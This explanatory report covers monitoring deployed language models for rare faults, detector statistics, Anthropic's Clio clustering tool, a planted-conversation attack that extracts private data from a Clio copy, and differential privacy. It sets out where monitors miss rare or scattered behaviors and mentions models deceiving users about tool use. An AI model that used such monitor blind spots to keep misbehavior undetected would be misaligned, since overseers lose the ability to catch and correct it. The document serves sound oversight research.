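# Monitoring deployed language models for rare behaviors while protecting users' privacy

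## Why rare behaviors appear after release, and how detection is measured

Language models are programs that generate text. They run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software. Developers test a model before release on far fewer requests than it will later answer, so some faults are too rare to appear in testing but still happen every day once many people use the model. To find these faults, a person or program has to examine real conversations, which can include medical histories and company secrets that users do not expect the developer's staff to read. Much of the work on monitoring is therefore about finding faults while reading as little as possible.

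A rare behavior is something a model does in a very small share of its responses, such as one in 100,000. That share is the behavior's prevalence. Measuring prevalence by conversation or by user gives very different figures. Suppose each conversation has ten responses and each user receives 200 responses a month. A fault that occurs in one response in 100,000, spread evenly across conversations and users, would then appear in roughly one conversation in 10,000 and affect roughly one user in 500 each month.

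### Wide use as repeated sampling

A language model picks each word, or piece of a word, at random from candidates weighted by probability, so the same prompt can produce different responses. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) treat each response as one draw of a random variable and warn that events in the tail of the distribution may never appear in a finite sample. Every user request adds another draw, and so another chance for such an event to occur.

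If a behavior has probability p per response, N responses contain it pN times on average. The chance that it appears at least once is one minus the chance that no response contains it, or 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million, a test of 100,000 responses will contain 0.1 cases on average and has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one, so the developer will probably release the model without having seen the behavior. If the released model gives 100 million responses a day, the behavior will occur about 100 times a day.

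Test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a United Nations University article on the research in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). If each message received one response, a behavior that appears in one in a million responses would occur 2,500 times a day at that volume.

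*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies query volume by failure probability, and describes the result as a first approximation that leaves out correlated and adversarial use. The expected count doesn't require responses to be independent, as long as p is the correct average failure probability. Independence does matter for calculating the chance of seeing at least one case, which is the number a test depends on.

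### What a clean test rules out

If a test of n responses contains no cases of a behavior, the 95% upper bound on the behavior's rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is the rate p that would still leave a 5% chance of finding no cases, so it solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives pn ≈ 3 when p is small. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalizing the bound in 1983. Kaur calculates that at a harm rate of 1%, a developer needs 299 clean prompts to keep the risk of wrongly passing a model below 5%, close to the 300 that the rule gives. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for estimating how many records in a large collection match a description, uses the 90% level, where the bound is about 2.3/n.

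If a test of 100,000 responses finds no occurrences, the upper bound on the behavior's rate is three in 100,000. In the example, that would allow up to 3,000 occurrences a day, thirty times the true number. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million responses with no occurrences, each checked by a method that would have detected the behavior. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) preregistered the hypothesis that no new misaligned behavior would occur in ChatGPT traffic at or above a detectable rate of about 0.003%, which is also three in 100,000.

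Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change anyone's opinion. The calculation compares two hypotheses, that the harm rate is p and that it is half of p. A clean run of 100,000 prompts halves the odds of the worse hypothesis only if p is at least 1.4 in 100,000. A clean result is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer. If p is one in a million, the same formula lowers the odds by about 5%.

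The estimates so far concern one behavior that somebody has thought to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) considers the chance that the next response contains a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. It treats this as a version of an old problem about species, which is to estimate how likely the next animal caught is to belong to a new one. The classic Good-Turing estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If 100,000 test responses contained five kinds of failure that each occurred once, about five in 100,000 later responses would show a new kind, or about 5,000 responses on the first day of the example. These may include many different behaviors, each with a rate far below the rule-of-three bound. The paper adds a bound that stays valid however often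 the developer checks it before deciding to stop testing. An ordinary bound loses its guarantee under repeated checking, because a tester who keeps looking will eventually stop at a misleadingly low value. The method still requires some way of deciding whether two failures are of the same kind, which for free text is a matter of judgment.

### Uneven traffic, and users who want the behavior

The probability p differs from prompt to prompt. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 million responses from a small model to each of 20 real user prompts and checked them for seven behaviors, such as profanity. Among the 108 pairs of prompt and behavior with at least 500 cases, the probability ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten. When p varies, the chance of at least one case is one minus the product of (1 − p) across all queries. Jones and colleagues observe that much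 of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest p, and they use this pattern to forecast rare behaviors from small tests.

Two faults with the same average rate can therefore require different searches. One might occur in one in a million responses, whatever the subject. Another might occur in one in ten responses to a single type of request, which makes up one in 100,000 of all requests. Both produce 100 cases a day. A test set of any size will miss the second fault if it lacks that type of request, while 29 tries at the right request give a 95% chance of seeing it. The few people who make such requests will encounter the fault often. Software that groups conversations by topic, such as Anthropic's Clio, is more likely to detect the concentrated fault than the scattered one.

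Whether the user wants the behavior also matters. In a model failure, the model does something its user did not ask for, such as misreporting what a tool returned. In misuse, the user wants the harmful output, and the harm usually falls on someone else. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of behavior, divided into misaligned actions, such as deceiving the user about tool use, and disallowed content, such as sexual material. Disallowed content can be both misuse and a model failure, since a user may have requested it and the model was wrong to comply.

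The arithmetic suits failures better than misuse. A user whom the model has misled may complain, but one who has obtained instructions for a weapon will not. Someone seeking such instructions also rewords a failed request and tries again, so the chance of success changes between attempts. For misuse, the number of users is often more informative than the number of responses, because 10,000 attempts from one account are one case to investigate.

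### Coverage and latency

Once a model is in use, the developer can look for a behavior in its traffic. Coverage is the share of the behavior's occurrences that a monitoring system can find. It is the product of three factors: the share of traffic open to analysis, the fraction of that traffic the system samples, and recall, which is the share of real cases that the detector flags. The detector may be a classifier, which is a model trained to sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless, or an AI judge, which is a general language model prompted to read a conversation and assess whether something went wrong.

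For most of their experiments, Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, employee traffic, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding product Codex and the API, through which other companies build on the models. They also excluded conversations with attached files because their software could not process them. OpenAI may run other checks on the excluded traffic, but the researchers could not have found a fault in this study that arises only when a model reads an attachment.

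If half of the 100 million daily responses are open to analysis, the system samples 100,000 of that half (0.2%), and recall is 80%, then coverage is 0.5 × 0.002 × 0.8, or 0.08%. The system would find, on average, 0.08 of the 100 occurrences each day.

Detection latency is the time from the first occurrence of a behavior to the moment the developer recognizes it. It has stages. The behavior occurs; a sample happens to include a case; the detector flags it; a person reviews the flag; and someone recognizes that the developer has a problem. For a behavior spread evenly over traffic, the expected wait for the first flag is

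1 / (p × samples per day × recall).

With the figures above, the average wait for the first flag is 1 / (0.000001 × 100,000 × 0.8), or 12.5 days, during which the behavior occurs about 1,250 times. The wait varies a good deal, with an 8% chance of a flag on the first day and a 5% chance of none after 37 days. A perfect detector would shorten the average wait only to 10 days, whereas ten times as many samples would shorten it to 1.25 days. If the detector ran on every response, the first flag would come after about 18 minutes on average.

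The formula covers only the time up to the flag. Scanning stored conversations once a week can add as many as seven days, and the queue for human review adds more. Recognizing the behavior can take longest, because a single odd response looks like an accident. If reviewers need five cases before they see a pattern, the expected wait in the example grows to 62.5 days.

### Why most alarms are false

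Running a detector on everything looks like the obvious remedy, and rarity spoils it. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, depends on recall and on the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags. It also depends on prevalence. In the form that *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that monitor language models, uses with slightly different terms:

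precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate).

Take a behavior with a prevalence of one in 100,000 and a detector with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which sounds excellent. Ten million responses contain 100 real cases, of which the detector flags 90. They also contain 9,999,900 harmless responses, of which it flags about 10,000. Fewer than 1% of its flags are right. The same detector does very differently at other rates:

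| Prevalence | Precision | False alarms per real case found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 1.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 11 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 111 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.09% | 1,111 |

Measured detectors can produce mostly false alarms even when bad cases are not very rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) includes a detector that ranks a random attack above a random harmless case 88% of the time. When attacks made up 2% of cases, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one, and at 0.1% its calculated precision was 0.4%. Detectors also flagged harmless cases more often when those cases resembled attacks. *HALLMARK* (2026), which covers checking citations for fabrication, found that if 2% of entries were bad, about 24 of every 25 entries flagged by GPT-5.1 would be false alarms.

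If a behavior appears in one in 100,000 examples, a detector with 90% recall needs a false-positive rate of about nine in a million for half its flags to be right. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low takes about 330,000 harmless examples with no false alarms. False positives are also a problem when monitoring only a sample. At 100,000 samples a day, a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces 100 false flags daily, so reviewers in the earlier example would check about 1,250 of them in the time it takes for one real case to arrive.

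### What practitioners find hard

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. Based on this work, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Model failures mostly fall under functionality and misuse under security, so monitoring for one is classified separately from monitoring for the other.

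Several of the complaints concern coverage. Participants asked how to review system logs without invading users' privacy, and privacy commitments to business customers can prevent a company from sharing the records. Logs are also scattered across distributed infrastructure. Recall is hard to measure without ground truth, meaning reliable labels that show which outputs were wrong. For live traffic, such labels are often late or expensive, and sometimes unavailable. Participants also wanted baselines, and thresholds for how far a system may drift from them before someone must act.

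On latency, Rao and colleagues report that human review has trouble keeping up with fast rollouts and that nobody has settled how often "continuous" monitoring should happen. Surveying users is an imperfect substitute because most people ignore pop-up surveys and those who answer tend to be unhappy. These are opinions from workshop notes, which give no detection rates, so they are better evidence of where practitioners struggle than of how much.

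Few measurements of monitoring performance have been published. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources on machine-learning systems of all kinds. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 had one offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live production. The coverage product and the waiting-time formula both depend on recall, but most of these tools have no published recall figure for real traffic.

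## Clio: grouping conversations without reading them

Unlike the detectors discussed so far, Clio (short for "Claude insights and observations") doesn't need a description of the behavior to look for. It sorts a large sample of conversations into groups of similar ones and titles each group, so an analyst can scan the titles for anything unexpected. Anthropic built it for traffic to its Claude models. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain how it works in *Clio* and print most of its prompts. They compare it to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing any one person's searches.

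### From conversations to clusters

A run starts with a random sample of conversations from Claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. An analyst interested in only one subject can have a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, read each conversation and answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether it relates to US politics. Clio then analyzes only the conversations that got a yes.

Clio next extracts facets, which are attributes of a conversation. Ordinary code can compute some of them, such as the number of turns. For the rest, Haiku answers a question about the conversation, such as what the user's overall request is, which languages appear, or how concerning the exchange is on a scale from 1 to 5. Answers to open-ended questions can be up to two sentences long and must omit all proper nouns, including the names of people and places. The prompt also includes an instruction to be specific about harmful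 content, because a summary that avoided mentioning anthrax, for example, would be useless for monitoring.

An embedding model then turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm treats these lists as points in space and divides them into k clusters. It assigns each point to the nearest of k centers, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Every point ends up in some cluster, however badly it fits. Tamkin and colleagues choose k, which can be many thousands, based on the sample size. They keep the exact values secret because someone running a coordinated operation could use them to work out how small to keep it to avoid forming its own cluster.

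A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes a title and a two-sentence description for each cluster. It reads 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 nearest summaries outside it, so that the title can show what distinguishes the cluster. Its instructions require a title that reflects most of the summaries, not just one or two.

Thousands of cluster titles are too many to read as a list, so Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. It embeds their titles and descriptions, divides them into neighborhoods of about 40 clusters, and has Claude propose broader categories for each neighborhood. Claude then merges duplicate categories, assigns each cluster to the category that fits best, and renames each category to match its contents. Clio repeats the process until the top level is short enough to browse. Analysts can explore the result as a tree or a two-dimensional map. They can also color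 it by another facet, such as the share of refusals, and see how a cluster has changed over time.

One published example comes from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A user asked how to reduce the load on a graphics processor while fine-tuning a language model. Clio put the request in a cluster about technical guidance on developing language models. The level above was about machine-learning algorithms, and the top level was "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields", which would give someone browsing from the top down little idea of what the cluster contained.

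### Four layers of privacy protection

Tamkin and colleagues count information as private if it could identify a person, a small group or a specific organization, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15. Clio has four layers of protection against showing it to analysts, in this order:

1. The model that summarizes each conversation leaves out private details.
2. Clio discards any cluster below the aggregation threshold, which is a minimum number of conversations and of separate accounts.
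3. The model that writes the cluster's title and description leaves out private details again.
4. A model reads the finished titles and descriptions and removes every cluster that still contains private information.

Only the aggregation threshold is a fixed rule, and Tamkin and colleagues do not publish its value. The other layers depend on a model following its instructions. The researchers considered differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that one person's data can change the published result only slightly, but they found it hard to apply to free text and relied on measurement instead.

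To measure privacy, the researchers prompted Claude to act as an auditor and rate text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). They counted text rated 1 or 2 as containing private information. About 10% of raw conversations did, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The paper's main text gives the sample as 5,000 conversations, but a table in the appendix lists 25,000. The auditor was right on 98% of a test set of 1,237 examples, some with fictional private details that people and models had inserted.

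The audit found no private clusters, which is encouraging, but it probably examined only a small number of clusters. In their cost estimate, Tamkin and colleagues assume 100 conversations per cluster. At that size, 5,000 conversations would form 50 clusters, and by the rule of three, up to 6% of clusters could contain private information without the audit finding any. With 25,000 conversations, the bound would be 1.2%. The same model audits the clusters and removes private ones in the fourth layer, so any kind of leak it cannot recognize would reach analysts and also be missed by the audit. The audit used ordinary traffic and did not test deliberate attacks on Clio, which researchers have since tried.

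### What the accuracy tests covered

Reviewers at Anthropic checked the summaries of 200 conversations by hand, half chosen at random and half flagged by automated safety tools. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests but tended to keep the more harmful ones. The reviewers also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters and found that about 3% of the conversations did not clearly belong in their cluster.

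To test the whole pipeline, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio grouped the conversations without being given the topics, then matched each cluster to one of the 20. This put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations about subjects such as illegal drug manufacturing. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to overlap between the topics and partly to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which affected how it wrote and processed the test data.

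These are good results for common topics. The average topic in the first set had about 970 conversations, or 5% of the data. That is 5,000 times the prevalence of a behavior that occurs in one conversation in 100,000. Clio's recall for rare behaviors is unknown, because Tamkin and colleagues do not report planting a few dozen cases in a sample of millions to see whether Clio would put them in one cluster with a title that reveals the behavior.

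Running Clio is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 to process, of which $45 pays for Haiku to read and summarize them. The estimate uses 2024 prices and assumes an average conversation of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Agent transcripts can be far longer. By the same calculation, 100,000 transcripts of 50,000 tokens each would cost about $1,270.

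### Safety runs and research runs

Anthropic applies all of Clio's privacy layers only when it uses Clio for research. For safety work, it turns off the aggregation threshold and the cluster audit, and staff can trace results back to individual accounts. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* calls this "a different version" of Clio. Only a small number of authorized staff can see the results. Safety runs can also include some API traffic, which the published research leaves out.

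With Clio, staff do not need to read users' conversations at random. But if a cluster looks suspicious, designated members of the Trust and Safety team, which enforces Anthropic's usage rules, may read flagged conversations in a secure environment.

Tamkin and colleagues treat clusters as leads, and Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts based on them. The manual check suggests why, since if 3% of the conversations in a cluster of 1,000 do not clearly belong there, a ban on everyone behind the cluster would be based on the wrong grouping for about 30 conversations.

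### What Clio found in 2024

The best-documented case is a network of automated accounts that used Claude to produce spam for search engines. The accounts asked for keywords on the same topic, and no single conversation broke the rules. According to Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*, which draws on interviews with the researchers, the accounts seemed to have worded their prompts to get past Anthropic's normal filters. On Clio's map, they appeared as a separate group away from the popular topics. Trust and Safety staff investigated and removed the accounts.

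Clio also found a large cluster of sexually explicit role-play from many accounts that all used the same complicated prompt structure. Anthropic removed these accounts for coordinating, since it does not generally ban a user for a single violation of this kind. In another case, investigators traced heavy traffic from several accounts to people reselling access to Claude. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse*, Anthropic told reporters that Clio had caught malicious uses that the company's existing tools missed. Those tools search for particular keywords or predicted kinds of misuse.

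In all three cases, many conversations had something in common, as clustering requires. Anthropic has not published how many conversations were involved, so outsiders cannot calculate how rare each behavior was when Clio found it.

The company also ran Clio when it expected surprises. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer, then clustered a large sample of conversations in which Claude had done so. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the blog post that accompanied the paper, describes this as a search for capabilities and harms that testing might have missed. Staff used the results to refine safety measures and act against accounts, but neither the post nor the paper names a specific fault that the search found.

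Before the US election of November 2024, analysts selected conversations about politics and voting and clustered them. Most clusters were harmless, such as explanations of the political system. Others led to further runs, some manual review and the removal of accounts. The removals were mostly for ordinary campaigning, which Anthropic's rules forbid. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports that election-related activity made up under 0.5% of overall use, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the vote. It also reports about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide over the year, but doesn't separate those that began with Clio.

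Nearly all the published findings concern misuse. Tamkin and colleagues also use Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers, but they give no case in which it revealed Claude misleading users or misreporting its work. One likely reason is that the facets used for clustering in their study describe what the user asked for, so a wrong answer to a question about tax law would be in the same cluster as a correct one.

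### How rare a behavior can be

According to Tamkin and colleagues, one of Clio's fundamental limitations is that it is not useful for finding rare but possibly very consequential behaviors, "such as a single example of extreme misuse", because it identifies patterns across many conversations. They add that Clio cannot prove that a behavior is absent.

A rough calculation shows how many conversations a research run needs before a rare behavior can reach analysts. It assumes that analysts may see a cluster only if it contains at least 50 conversations. If a behavior occurs in a share p of conversations, a sample of 50/p conversations will contain 50 cases on average. For a behavior that occurs in one conversation in 100,000, that is five million conversations, which would cost about $2,440 at the published rate. A sample of that size has only about an even chance of containing at least 50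 cases. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 6.2 million conversations and $3,000.

| Conversations analyzed | Estimated cost | Expected cases of a 1-in-100,000 behavior | Lowest prevalence that gives 50 cases on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $49 | 1 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 500,000 | $244 | 5 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 million | $488 | 10 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 2.28 million | $1,114 | 23 | 1 in 46,000 |
| 5 million | $2,441 | 50 | 1 in 100,000 |
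| 50 million | $24,405 | 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The largest run that Tamkin and colleagues list, a comparison of languages, covered 2.28 million conversations, and their survey of general use covered one million. Under the assumed threshold, an analyst would probably not have seen a separate cluster for a one-in-100,000 behavior in either run. The accounts rule can increase the number of cases needed, because 50 cases from three users might involve too few people.

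The cost is clearly manageable, but getting the 50 cases into one cluster that contains little else is harder. If only half of them land in the same cluster, the required sample doubles to ten million conversations. Dividing five million conversations into 5,000 clusters gives an average of 1,000 each, so even if all 50 cases land in one cluster, they make up 5% of it. The model that writes the title reads 50 summaries from the cluster and is instructed to name what most of them share. Only two or three would describe the behavior, so the analyst would see a title about something else. With clusters of 100 conversations, the 50 cases would make up half of one and might well shape its title, but the analyst would have 50,000 titles to look through.

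Screening can help if the behavior belongs to a known subject. Suppose it occurs only in conversations about elections, which make up 1% of traffic. Its prevalence among those conversations is then one in 1,000. Haiku still has to read five million conversations to find the 50,000 about elections, but clusters of 100 would produce only 500 titles. But the analyst has to suspect the subject beforehand, as Anthropic did with computer use and the election.

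A larger sample does not help Clio isolate a fault that occurs at the same rate whatever the subject. About one conversation in 100,000 in each cluster will contain the fault, no matter how many conversations Clio processes. To group these cases, an analyst would need a facet that describes the model's conduct, which Clio allows because a facet can be any question about a conversation. For example, Haiku could list the assistant's mistakes, and Clio could cluster the lists. This would find a scattered fault only if Haiku detected the mistake, and false alarms would again be a problem because the fault is rare. If Haiku wrongly reported a particular mistake in one harmless conversation in 1,000, false reports would outnumber real ones by about 100 to one in the resulting cluster.

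Switching off the minimum threshold of 50 for a safety run does not change the clustering. K-means still groups a lone case with its nearest neighbors, and the cluster's title still describes the majority. A staff member could find the case by opening that cluster, but would first need a reason to open it.

### How long detection takes

Tamkin and colleagues do not say how long detection took in any of their cases. The spam network comes closest to allowing an estimate. Anthropic dates its discovery to late September 2024, but Platformer's December 2024 article says only that the accounts had begun "earlier this year", so the delay could have been anywhere from a few days to almost nine months. Clio had been in development for only about six months when the article appeared, so it may not have existed when the spam began.

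Each published Clio run covered one to three weeks of traffic. If Anthropic starts clustering only at the end of such a period, a behavior that begins on the first day goes unexamined for at least that long. Anthropic has not disclosed how often it runs Clio for safety purposes.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a model gives 100 million responses a day, ten to a conversation, and that half of the ten million conversations are open to analysis. A behavior found in one of every 100,000 conversations would occur in 100 conversations a day. Running Clio on every available conversation would collect 50 cases in one day, for about $2,440. Running it on 1% of them would take 100 days to collect as many, and the behavior would occur in 10,000 conversations in that time. Both estimates assume that the clustering works perfectly and that an analyst notices the cluster as soon as it appears.

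### Use in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic was still extending Clio to all of its enforcement systems when it introduced the tool. By April 2025, its investigators were using Clio with classifiers and hierarchical summarization, which condenses individual interactions into summaries and then analyzes the summaries together. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) covers four operations they investigated, including a network of more than 100 social media accounts with political aims and a novice who was writing malware. Anthropic did not say which tool found which case. Knowing which one found the malware case would be most informative, since that case involved one person and Clio is weakest on single cases.

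By August 2025, Anthropic was using Clio and hierarchical summarization for different purposes. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists Clio as the company's tool for measuring how people use Claude, and says that research with it can inform safeguards. The company uses hierarchical summarization to monitor computer use and potentially harmful cyber activity, although it had used Clio for computer use less than a year before. It gives no reason for the change. Hierarchical summarization looks for concerns about an account, so it can identify a user whose requests are suspicious only in combination, even if nobody else is doing the same thing.

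There is less public information about 2026. Anthropic used Clio that year in a welfare assessment, a study of whether Claude Mythos Preview might have experiences or interests that matter morally. According to the *Clio* entry in an online guide to the model's system card, the researchers clustered Claude.ai conversations to find the kinds that drew negative, neutral or positive emotional expression from earlier models. They used these clusters as starting points for simulated conversations. Clusters from Clio also informed 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks in a test of which work the model prefers.

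## What privacy protection costs in detection

Three of Clio's four privacy layers depend on a language model following instructions, and Anthropic's audit tested them only on ordinary traffic. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested whether an outsider could defeat the layers by planting conversations in the traffic that Clio analyzes.

### An attack on a copy of Clio

An attacker plants conversations meant to land in the same cluster as a target's conversation and make the published description reveal something private about the target. The researchers assumed that the attacker can open a few accounts and read the published clusters, and knows which models the system uses and its minimum cluster size. The attacker also knows the target's age, gender and one symptom, and has a list of diseases the target might have.

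The researchers built a local copy of Anthropic's system instead of using the live one. They ran it with four model families on 1,000 WildChat conversations plus one of 100 invented medical conversations. The Claude version used Haiku 3 for the summaries and Sonnet 4.5 for the cluster descriptions, in place of Sonnet 3.5, which was no longer available.

A model that guessed from the known facts alone named the right disease for 22% of targets. With the clusters, the attack succeeded for 39% of targets on the Claude version and 81% on the version built with Alibaba's Qwen models. A more cautious attacker, who answers only when a matching cluster names a disease, answered for 17 of the 100 targets on the Claude version, all correctly, and for 65 on the Qwen version, with one error.

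The attack weakens as traffic grows. When the cautious attacker knew five symptoms, it got an answer for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The answers at the largest size were all correct, though guessing from five symptoms would have been right about half the time. Some of Anthropic's studies have covered millions of conversations, where the rate is probably lower still, but the researchers did not measure it at that size.

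The most damaging result concerns the last layer, the model that audits finished descriptions. Annamalai and colleagues gave this model 163 descriptions from which the attack had recovered the right disease. The model flagged none and gave 58% the top privacy rating, on the grounds that they contained no names or places and age and gender are common facts. Anthropic's 2024 audit found no private clusters, but it relied on the same kind of auditor, so its result is weaker evidence of privacy than it seemed.

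Revealing a user's disease without their name is arguably hardly a leak, and Clio's prompts mention names and phone numbers but not illnesses. The researchers therefore also tried to extract API keys, which are passwords for software, and recovered 56 of 100. The keys were an easier target because the invented users had asked the model to reproduce them exactly.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic responded promptly when the researchers reported the problem. It commented on how feasible the attack was, acknowledged the overall risk, and said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content and tighter access to Clio.

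Anthropic gave a fuller answer to the planted-conversation attack in August 2026, after three outside research groups had designed studies of Claude traffic using Clio, by then renamed Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) calls planting conversations possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". Anthropic publishes the sampling period only after a study, so an attacker would not know when to act. The planted conversations would also have to survive random sampling and human review. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published clusters and failed. They did not test this attack, because they worked from finished results and planted nothing. Annamalai and colleagues add that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance.

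The risk to an ordinary user currently looks small, but nobody can say how small, because the protection depends on how particular models respond to particular prompts.

Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, after the Imperial team linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. A higher minimum hides more behaviors. If it rose from the 50 conversations assumed earlier to 500, a study would need 50 million conversations instead of five million to collect enough cases of a behavior that occurs in one conversation in 100,000.

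Privacy also makes analysis errors harder to catch. Anthropic reports that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and that no one can read the conversations to check them. It withheld all the results of one question from the Oxford group for this reason. Questions about the model's own conduct are especially prone to such errors. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one even where nothing went wrong, so Anthropic advises researchers to allow the answer "nothing notable".

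### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a published result can reveal, whatever an attacker knows or plants. It compares two datasets, x and x′, that differ by one record, such as one conversation. A randomized program M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set of possible results E,

Pr[M(x) is in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) is in E] + δ.

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of a result, to a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7, so a result that had a 1% chance without someone's conversation can have at most about a 2.7% chance with it. With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, which is a very weak limit. Delta is a small extra probability, often one in a million or less, that the factor does not cover. Programs satisfy differential privacy by adding random noise. Privacy loss accumulates across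 analyses, so two analyses of the same data with ε = 1 can together reveal as much as one with ε = 2.

Suppose a developer wants to publish how many users encountered each kind of problem, counting each user once. The program adds a random whole number to each count and publishes only the results above a threshold. The threshold must be high enough to protect a user who is the only one to encounter some kind of problem. Without that user, that kind of problem could not appear in the published results, so under the privacy guarantee it may appear with probability at most δ when the user is included.

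With ε = 1, the standard noise for whole numbers is at least m with probability e^(−m) / (1 + e^(−1)), which first drops below one in a million at m = 14. If the developer publishes only noisy counts above 14, a group of one user has less than a one-in-a-million chance of appearing. A group of ten users appears 0.5% of the time, while a group of 20 appears 99.8% of the time. With ε = 0.1, the threshold rises to about 130.

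A cleverer program could not do much better, because the limit follows from the privacy definition. Suppose a report would never mention a certain failure unless it had occurred. If it occurred in one user's conversation, the report can mention it with probability at most one in a million. If it occurred in ten conversations, each with a different user, the limit is about 1.3%. The same limits apply whether the detail is a user's rare illness or a model's dangerous advice about that illness.

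A threshold of 14 is still lower than the 50 assumed for Clio. If a behavior occurs in one conversation in 100,000, two million conversations, each with a different user, will contain 20 cases on average. The developer could publish that count if it already had a reliable way to recognize the cases. But finding an unexpected behavior requires clustering, where the noise does more harm.

### What Urania loses

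Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a pipeline similar to Clio that satisfies differential privacy from start to finish. It works as follows:

1. Urania summarizes each conversation and embeds the summary, as Clio does.
2. A noisy version of k-means finds cluster centers, and the program assigns each conversation to the nearest one.
3. The program adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips clusters that fall below a threshold.
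4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The program adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent keywords.
5. A language model writes the description from those keywords alone.

The privacy guarantee holds even if a language model doesn't follow its instructions, because each description depends on the conversations only through the noisy clusters and counts. The total ε is the sum of the ε used in each step.

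Liu and colleagues tested the pipeline on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured what share of the topics in summaries from a simplified Clio, which had no formal privacy guarantee, also appeared in the pipeline's summaries. The totals below include one unit for cluster sizes and one for choosing the keywords.

| ε for clustering | ε for keyword counts | Total ε | Topics recovered |
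|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | Unlimited | 91% |
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% |

With a total privacy budget of 17, one conversation can make a result up to 24 million times as likely. In theory that is almost no protection, yet about a fifth of the topics are already lost. With a total of 5, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the loss to the noisy clustering, which places many centers far from any actual conversations.

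Lowering the clustering ε from 10 to 8 removed only 11% of the clusters but 36% of the topics. The researchers suspect that the clustering leaves out certain kinds of conversation altogether, though they could not tell which. Small topics are the most likely to be lost, since a few conversations have little influence on where a noisy cluster center ends up. A fault also cannot appear in any description if none of the 200 words in the keyword list describes it.

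A language model comparing the two kinds of summary chose the private ones 62% to 70% of the time. But the comparison used randomly sampled conversations, so losing a rare topic would barely affect the score.

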